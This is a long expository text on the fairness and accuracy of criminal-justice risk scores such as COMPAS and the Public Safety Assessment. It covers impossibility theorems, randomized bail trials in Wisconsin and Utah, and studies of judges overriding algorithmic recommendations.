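A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. "Medium or high" covers scores from 5 to 10, so if a larger share of one group's flagged members score 9 or 10, that group's flagged members will reoffend more often. By race, COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at the cut-offs people proposed, but its error rates differed by race at all of them.

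COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. Fewer than 50 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5 (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools, and its Supreme Court accepted them in *State v. Loomis*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies that validate risk tools report calibration, so nobody can say how common such failures are elsewhere.

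### Why no score can meet all three

Chouldechova's argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate $p$ is the share of people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, meaning that they score above the cut-off. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so predictive parity means that the groups have equal PPVs.

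A group of $N$ people contains $pN$ reoffenders and $(1-p)N$ others. The number of flagged people who reoffend is therefore $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$, and the number of flagged people who don't is $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)N$. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of the second number to the first is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$:

$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{(1-\text{FNR})\,p} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

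Rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
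| Reoffend and have a high score (65% of them) | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone with a high score (60% of whom reoffend) | 650 | 390 |
| High score but do not reoffend | 260 | 156 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 = 43% | 156/840 = 19% |

A developer could equalise the error rates instead, for example at an FPR of 30 percent and an FNR of 35 percent. The PPV would then be 68 percent in the first group and 48 percent in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

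In Broward, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, with the same PPV for both groups, would have raised the Black false negative rate from 28 to about 70 percent. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, since even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates. She also calculated that if every flagged person served an extra year, unequal error rates would make the average Black non-reoffender in Broward serve about two and a half months more than the average white one.

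Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores with no cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

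The reason takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of non-reoffenders and $y$ that of reoffenders, the same in both groups. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p\,(1-y) = (1-p)\,x.$$

With imperfect prediction, $p/(1-p)$ must equal $x/(1-y)$, which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only other solution is perfect prediction, where $y=1$ and $x=0$. Even satisfying all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

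### Judges face the same conflict

Both arguments apply to human decisions as well as algorithms. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that their theorem also holds for scores from "a system of human decision-makers". A judge who detains some defendants and releases others has a false positive rate, a false negative rate and a PPV for each group, and the same identity connects them. If base rates differ, the judge can't equalise all three.

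Unfairness is much harder to detect in a judge than in an algorithm. Judges do not record a probability for each defendant, so nobody can check whether a judge's "70 percent" means the same for Black and white defendants. Nobody can observe the threshold a judge applies either, or what detained defendants would have done if released. ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because every defendant had a score on file. It did not compare them with the errors Broward's judges would have made unaided, so its findings cannot show that COMPAS made decisions less fair. When researchers compared a model with judges in New York, they found that the model could have narrowed racial disparities in jailing.

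### What equal error rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to measure how much fairness constraints reduce a court's ability to prevent violent crime. They assumed that a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible while jailing a given number of people. The best rule is then to detain everyone above a single risk threshold, regardless of race. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race.

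They fitted their own model to the 2013–14 Broward data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. The model predicted arrest for violent crime within two years and did not use race. Then they simulated detaining the riskiest 30 percent, with and without each constraint.

| Constraint | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
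| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means the single threshold would have released the person. The increases in crime are relative to crime under that threshold, and they come from a simulation in which the court always follows the rule.

The single threshold would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32 percent and 14 percent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, but note that US courts would examine race-specific thresholds under their strictest standard of review. They also suggest that courts could reduce the harm without separate thresholds by collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall, or supervising risky defendants in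 the community instead of jailing them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that error rates are a poor measure of fairness because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects outcome tests of lending. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people both have a reoffending rate of 30 percent. Everyone in group A has a 30 percent risk, while half of group B has a 10 percent risk and the other half a 50 percent risk. A court that detains anyone above 40 percent detains nobody from A and 50 people from B, of whom 25 would not have reoffended. B has 70 non-reoffenders in total, so its false positive rate is 36 percent and A's is zero, even though the court applied the same threshold to both groups and its risk estimates were accurate.

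But the same example shows that calibration guarantees little. Group A might be as varied as group B, and the developer might have given all its members a score of 30 percent because the model ignored their criminal records. The scores would still be calibrated, and the court would release every high-risk member of A. Banks once did something similar when they judged applicants by neighbourhood alone and so refused loans to creditworthy minority applicants. There is no evidence that Northpointe did this deliberately, but a developer can do it by accident, and checking the scores against outcomes will not reveal it.

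### Lay people against COMPAS

Whether any of these trade-offs are worth making depends partly on how well COMPAS predicts. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found it no more accurate or fair than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and prior offences. The participants predicted reoffending correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Both sets of predictions showed significant racial disparities.

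Dartmouth's announcement *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that a formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. It adds that courts had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders since 1998. The result reflects badly on a commercial product, but it hardly supports human judgement over algorithms, because the two-input formula is itself a learned policy.

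The experiment also gave its human participants unusually favourable conditions. They saw only a few facts, nearly all relevant, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it with 645 people and varied these conditions. They used the Broward data and two other sets of offenders, from studies published in 2002 and 2006. Officials had assessed the offenders in those two sets with a different tool, the LSI-R.

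Feedback made little difference on Dressel and Farid's original question. Participants were right 64 percent of the time with it and 62 percent without it, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Feedback mattered more when the outcome was rare. Only 11 percent of the Broward defendants had a new arrest for violent crime, and participants predicted this correctly 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it, against 89 percent for COMPAS. Participants had repeatedly seen the base rate and still predicted far too much violence. Judges rarely learn what became of the people they released, so the condition without feedback is closer to a courtroom.

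The 89 percent overstates how well COMPAS predicts, though, because predicting that nobody would commit violence would have been as accurate. Ranking people by risk is a better test. Given only a few facts, participants without feedback ranked offenders about as well as simple statistical models. The models did better than participants when Lin and colleagues supplied ten more facts, including employment and drug use. In one of the LSI-R groups, the half whom participants rated riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later returned to prison or jail, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The riskiest half by LSI-R score contained 74 percent, and the riskiest half according to a model fitted to the same facts contained 80 percent.

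The participants were still lay people reading tidy summaries, so the experiment can't show how well a judge would do after meeting the defendant. But it removes the main reason for thinking amateurs can match a statistical tool under ordinary conditions.

### When the police decide who counts as a reoffender

All these measures treat a new arrest as a new crime, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015.

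To see how unequal policing distorts each measure, suppose half the people in each of two groups of 100 reoffend. A score flags 50 people in each group, 40 of whom reoffend, so its results are the same for both groups. Now suppose police arrest 80 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 40 percent in the second, whatever their scores.

| | True figure, both groups | Recorded, heavily policed group | Recorded, lightly policed group |
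|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 42.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the arrest records, this fair score looks biased against the lightly policed group, whose flagged members seem to reoffend half as often. A developer who adjusted the score to match those records would raise the scores of the heavily policed group, creating a real bias that would not show up in a calibration test based on the same records. The false negative rate is accurate only because arrests in the example do not depend on the score. If police watched flagged people more closely, that rate would be wrong too.

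Scores that are calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime, which weakens Northpointe's defence. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel think arrests misrepresent crime most for low-level offences such as minor drug use. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested matches what victims report and what offenders say about themselves.

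In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use the distortion in arrest records to dispute the idea that fairness reduces public safety. If arrest records exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants, a constraint that releases more of them may bring decisions closer to the true risks. They also dispute the assumption that fewer false positives must mean more false negatives, citing research showing that many different models can be equally accurate on the same problem. Their case is strong for the general COMPAS score, which counts arrests for minor offences, but weaker against the estimates of 4 to 9 percent more crime, because those count only violent crime.

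Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalysed the 2013–14 Broward data and found that Black defendants received scores 12 to 19 percent higher than other defendants with the same recorded characteristics. For Hispanic defendants the gap was 5 to 9 percent. They call this a causal effect of race. But COMPAS does not use race, so the gap must come through inputs that their comparison did not hold equal. Whether it amounts to bias depends on whether those inputs predict crime or only arrest.

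Predicting violence alone would avoid much of the trouble with policing, but violent rearrests are rare, and that makes a high-risk label much less reliable. The identity above can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}},$$

where the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often reoffenders receive the label than other people do. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to violent rearrests before trial, which typically involve 2 to 5 percent of defendants. At a base rate of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 19 before even half of the people labelled high risk went on to a violent rearrest. For the COMPAS violence score in Broward, with medium scores included, it was 1.9. Recalibrating the score would not help, because that changes the probabilities attached to the scores and leaves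 the ranking of defendants as it was.

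## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a risk score affects a court that is free to ignore it. The New York simulation had assumed that a court would follow every recommendation, and ProPublica and Northpointe had argued about COMPAS scores without measuring how judges used them. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court saw a risk score in a random half of bail hearings. The score moved decisions slightly towards its recommendations but did not make them measurably more accurate. Crime, missed court dates and time in jail stayed the same.

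### The Public Safety Assessment

The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers built with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Dozens of American jurisdictions use it, including all of Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

The PSA uses nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history. It does not use race or sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own formula, which reflects its resources and tolerance of risk, to turn the three results into one recommendation.

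This tool is much simpler than the boosted trees in the New York simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights seem to come from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. It also predicts less well than the New York model. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports AUCs between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome.

### The hearings

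People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge. The judge can accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying, or set cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. The county was worried about racial disparities and wanted a risk tool. It also wanted to know whether the tool worked, so it designed the trial with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

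Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. White men made up 40 percent of the sample, non-white men 39 percent, white women 13 percent and non-white women 8 percent. About a quarter of defendants had a new arrest before their case ended. The paper's 2024 preprint reports how many times the judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation.

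| Decision | Hearings without the score | Hearings with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Judges who had not seen the score disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for judges who had seen it. Seeing the score therefore had some influence on who got cash bail, but it hardly changed the overall rate, which was about 25 percent in both arms.

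### How the trial measures a change in errors

Agreement with the score is only useful if the score is right, so the next step is to count errors. A false negative here is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest, and the records show all of these. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The records can't show what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is the problem of selective labels, so nobody can know the judges' total error rate in either arm.

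To compare the two arms, take an invented example in which each has 1,000 cases. Let $H$ be the number of harmless defendants in each arm, meaning those who would have no new arrest if released on a signature bond. Because hearings were randomly assigned to have the score or not, $H$ is the same in both arms, apart from random variation.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
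| Released on a signature bond | 700 | 680 | −20 |
| Released and rearrested (false negatives) | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Released and not rearrested | 550 | 540 | −10 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| Harmless but given cash bail (false positives) | $H-550$ | $H-540$ | +10 |

Every harmless defendant either went free or got cash bail, so the number of false positives is $H$ minus the number released and not rearrested. Subtracting one arm from the other removes the unknown:

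$$(H-540)-(H-550)=10.$$

In the example, $H$ could be anything from 550 to 850, so the judges without the score could have made anywhere from 0 to 300 false positives. Whatever the true number, the judges with the score made ten more. They gave cash bail to 20 more people, a net increase of ten who would have been rearrested and ten who would not.

Unlike filling in missing outcomes from similar files, the calculation needs no assumption about what the judges noticed in the courtroom. It does assume that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received the score, and the defence lawyer could have told the defendant about it, but this would matter only if it changed the defendant's behaviour. The calculation also assumes that hearings do not affect one another. The same judges heard cases in both arms, and if seeing the score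 taught them to decide differently in cases without it, the trial would understate the score's effect.

### The cost of a false positive

In the example, the score reduced false negatives by ten and increased false positives by ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. If $\ell$ is the cost of a false positive and a false negative costs 1, the change in total cost is

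$$-10+10\ell.$$

When a false positive is as bad as a false negative ($\ell=1$), the score makes no difference. If a false positive is half as bad, the score prevents the equivalent of five false negatives, and if it is twice as bad, the score adds the equivalent of ten. A court has to choose $\ell$ itself. People who think mainly of the victims of crime will choose a lower value than people who think of a defendant losing a job over a few days in jail.

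### Judges with the score

In the real trial, showing judges the score did not significantly change the number of false negatives, false positives or total errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same for white and non-white defendants and for men and women separately. They also found no significant evidence that judges were overriding the score in the right cases, for example by accepting a signature bond against its recommendation for people who then stayed out of trouble. Studies of overrides elsewhere have larger samples.

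A trial of this size could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three percentage points. The estimated change in how often judges agreed with the score had a standard error of 2 points, and judges' errors are harder to measure than their agreement.

An earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. These effects would widen an existing gap between the sexes. Racial differences in the judges' decisions did not change substantially.

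### The score without the judge

The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, but its recommendation is on file for every case, so we can put limits on how well it would have done. In 195 of the 943 hearings without the score, the judge accepted a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show what these defendants did next. If a quarter of them had a new arrest, as in the whole sample, giving them all cash bail would have avoided 49 false negatives and created 146 false positives.

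In another 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The assumption most favourable to the PSA is that all 89 were harmless, so following its advice would have removed 89 false positives. Even then, the PSA would have made 57 more false positives than the judges ($146-89$) and 49 fewer false negatives. The judges would do better whenever $57\ell > 49$, or $\ell$ is above about 0.86.

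Ben-Michael and colleagues did this calculation with the actual arrests, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and counted the judges as better only where the result was statistically significant. By that standard, judges deciding alone did better than the PSA deciding alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that threshold, the data are inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any value of $\ell$ between 0.01 and 100.

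Ben-Michael and colleagues state in their abstract that replacing the judge with the score makes decisions less accurate. That is too strong for new arrests in the whole sample, where the comparison is inconclusive if both kinds of error are weighted equally ($\ell=1$). There is much clearer evidence that using the PSA alone would lead to more unnecessary cash bail. The evidence against replacing the judge is also stronger for violent crime, where the preprint puts the threshold at 0.35. Only 5 percent of defendants had a new violent arrest, so nearly everyone who gets cash bail is a false positive by that measure, and a stricter rule does badly. The threshold for missed court dates was 1.63.

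The results differed between groups. The PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judges among non-white defendants and among men. It would also have made significantly more errors in total for non-white defendants, so the judges did better for that group even if false positives and false negatives count equally. The comparison was inconclusive for white defendants and for women. A county that adopted the PSA to reduce racial disparities, and then followed it automatically, might well have imposed unnecessary bail on more non-white people.

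Much of this comes from how strict the recommendation was. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judges set it in 25 percent, and a stricter rule usually produces more false positives. The strictness came from Dane County's own formula for combining the three scores. A more lenient formula would have produced fewer false positives and more false negatives with the same scores.

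### Llama 3 as the judge

The same method can test any rule that gives an answer for every case, including rules nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked for a decision with an explanation. Llama 3 was harsher than the judges. It would have set significantly more unnecessary cash bail, both overall and in every group by race and sex, without significantly reducing false negatives.

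The result is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is much less capable than current models. The prompt, which appears in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, also included an instruction to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", but it did not define "too high" or include figures on how often defendants in the county reoffend. The PSA's developers had at least fitted their weights to past outcomes. A stronger model with the same prompt would still have to guess how strict the county wanted it to be.

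### When to show the score

If the score helps in some cases and harms in others, a court could show it only where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to learn such a rule, requiring that any rule showing the score for one defendant also show it for anyone with higher risk scores. The best rule showed the score only when the risks of missing court and of a new arrest were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. A second rule, for when judges should follow the recommendation outright, selected similar cases.

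This resembles the finding from New York that judges make their clearest mistakes with the most and least risky defendants. But showing the score according to the rule would reduce errors by only about 1 percentage point, compared with never showing it. The rule is also unstable. In the preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried rules that instead show the score only for lower-risk defendants. For missed court dates, such a rule reduced estimated errors by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for the best rule that favoured high-risk cases. A court should not base a policy on such a rule without testing it on new cases.

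### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from around 40 percent of the cases in the trial and presented their findings as an illustration of the method. The full results had already come out in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which reports on all the cases with two years of follow-up.

The score changed the court's decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court had the score and 58 percent when it did not. A rise in cash bail of 500 dollars or less matched most of that drop. But 28 percent of all defendants were arrested again when the court had the score and 27 percent when it did not, a difference well within chance. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did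 not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA classified risk poorly in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than defendants with low scores. The second is that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that whether the judge set bail would change whether a defendant offended in only about 5 percent of cases. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced crime much by improving bail decisions.

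The second explanation also affects how to read the error counts. If a defendant would be arrested again with or without cash bail, the method counts cash bail as the correct decision, even though it doesn't prevent the arrest. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Triage Score* of risk scores in general and of evaluations that consider only what would happen after release. They argue that a court should distinguish people whom bail would stop from offending, people who would offend anyway, people who would not offend either way, and people who would offend only because of the bail, perhaps after losing their job while in jail.

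Dane County ended the randomisation before any of these results were available. The court began to receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### A second trial in Utah

Imai and colleagues also report on a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had read, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, unlike those in Dane County, who were more lenient than it. In more than half of all cases where the Utah judges were not shown the score, they set cash bail although the score recommended release without bail. When judges saw the score,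 the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent.

Whether this was an improvement again depends on how the harms are weighed. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the score were better. Together, the two trials suggest that the same score can shift courts' decisions in different directions, depending on how strict the local judges are and how the local formula turns scores into advice. Results from one county are therefore a poor guide to how the score will affect decisions in another.

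### Why the New York simulation can also be right

The New York simulation found large gains from an algorithm and the Dane County trial found none, but they tested different things. The simulated court always followed the algorithm, whereas Dane County judges saw a recommendation and departed from it in a quarter of cases, so even a very good score would have lost part of its effect.

The tools also differed, but this probably explains less than it seems to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, because the inputs are usually a few simple facts. The PSA's more serious weakness may be that its developers fixed one set of weights for the whole country, while the New York model learned from local cases.

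The decisions also differed. The New York study simulated keeping people in jail, which prevents them from missing court while they are there. Cash bail in Dane County often did not keep defendants in jail, because some paid it and went home. Some defendants with signature bonds stayed in jail at the request of immigration or other authorities. A false positive in Wisconsin is therefore an unnecessary demand for money, and only sometimes leads to unnecessary time in jail.

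The two studies also compared the algorithm alone with the judges in different ways. Kleinberg and colleagues held the share of defendants in jail constant and asked whether the algorithm would make better choices about whom to detain. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with the algorithm's stricter recommendations, so the algorithm's errors reflect both how well it ranked defendants and how often it recommended cash bail. To test the New York claim in Dane County, researchers could relax the PSA's formula until it recommended cash bail for 25 percent of defendants, matching the judges' rate, and calculate the same limits on its errors from the trial's existing records.

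## What happens when judges and child-protection staff can overrule the score

A judge and an algorithm are easiest to compare when both release the same share of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) makes this comparison for bail judges who saw a risk score and could override it. It finds that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, while the other 10 percent did better. In a child-protection office near Pittsburgh, staff who overrode a score made less racially unequal decisions than the score alone would have produced. The value of an override seems to depend on what the person knows that the algorithm doesn't, and on whether they can tell useful facts from distracting ones.

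### Measuring the value of an override

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's score adds up points for facts such as age, prior convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for defendants in the highest of six bands for risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

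A judge may override because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues took the share of defendants each judge released and asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. The measure for judge $j$ is

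$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among those the algorithm would have released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5 percent. If only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have done so, its rate is 15 percent and the judge's overrides cost 2.5 percentage points. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would score zero, however strict or lenient they were.

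Selective labels are a problem here too, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They took all defendants with scores below a given cut-off and plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of those released. They then fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off were released, as the algorithm would do. They repeated this for many cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate.

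The line does not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. A more cautious version extended the line only to the most lenient judge and put upper and lower limits on the rest. In that version, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Worse than the algorithm, and often worse than chance

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so it is much less certain than the 90 percent estimate, which has a standard error of 6.

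Angelova and colleagues report that 15.9 percent of the people judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. This is evidence that judges ranked defendants' risk badly. Universal release would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, because judges released only 83 percent of defendants.

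Different goals do not seem to explain the result. It was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have had. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

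The trial in Wisconsin found no such advantage for the algorithm alone. Unlike in Wisconsin, the developers in the mid-Atlantic city had fitted the score to local defendants, and the comparison held the release rate constant. But every judge there saw the score, so we cannot tell from this study whether they would have done even worse without it.

### What distinguishes the better judges

The better judges' results reflected more than luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after adjusting for statistical noise. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though the estimate is imprecise.

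That group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so some of its members may well have done worse. The group as a whole still did better than the algorithm.

| | Weaker judges | Better judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm, at the same release rate | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Results compared with a model of their own habits | Worse | Better |
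| Change in release rate after a shocking, unrelated case | 5.6 points lower | No significant change |

The better and weaker judges overrode the score equally often and for defendants with similar records. To find out how the groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. Following either model's predictions would have led to almost the same rate of misconduct. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their model's would have, and the weaker judges' led to more. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from information the algorithm didn't use.

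The researchers could see much of that information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that also gave the defendant's address, details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither was a good sign of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, though both predicted misconduct.

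Weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial for something else, judges as a whole lowered their release rate by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and statistically indistinguishable from zero for white defendants. Such an arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. The algorithm rated most of the additional people detained as safe, and misconduct among those released barely changed.

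In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The sample is small, but court records are consistent with their answers. For defendants with the same score, weaker judges set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, while better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

This last difference suggests another explanation for the better judges' success. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, these judges may have achieved good results by changing what defendants did after release, even if they were no better at predicting it. An algorithm that only chooses between release and detention can't do this. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, and both are reasons to value a good judge.

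### Recommendations that change decisions without adding information

A judge can also fail to override the score when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The usual explanation is that people trust the machine too much, but they may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence for the second explanation in more than 130,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges set bail over the phone and could hear whether the defendant had scored as low, moderate or high risk on a 12-question checklist. In June 2011, a new law recommended bail without cash for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist did not change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about risk. If judges used the recommendation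 only as information, their decisions should have stayed the same.

Instead, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without cash rose about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. But the law also required judges to consider the rating, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time.

Albright used the cut-offs between ratings to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of more judges hearing the rating. Before the law, defendants just below the high-risk cut-off got bail without cash 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, and the increase of 6.2 points combines both effects. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, only the rating changes, because both groups get the same recommendation. The gap there grew from 7.9 to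 9.9 points, which implies that judges had already been using the rating in about 80 percent of cases before the law ($7.9/9.9$). Allowing for the other 20 percent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the high-risk cut-off got bail without cash, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

Among people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, the chance of bail without cash also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, even though judges hardly needed a checklist to see that they were low risk.

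Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess make a similar argument in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, where they model a recommendation as a default and departing from it carries a penalty for the decision-maker. Judges' behaviour around elections gives this explanation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

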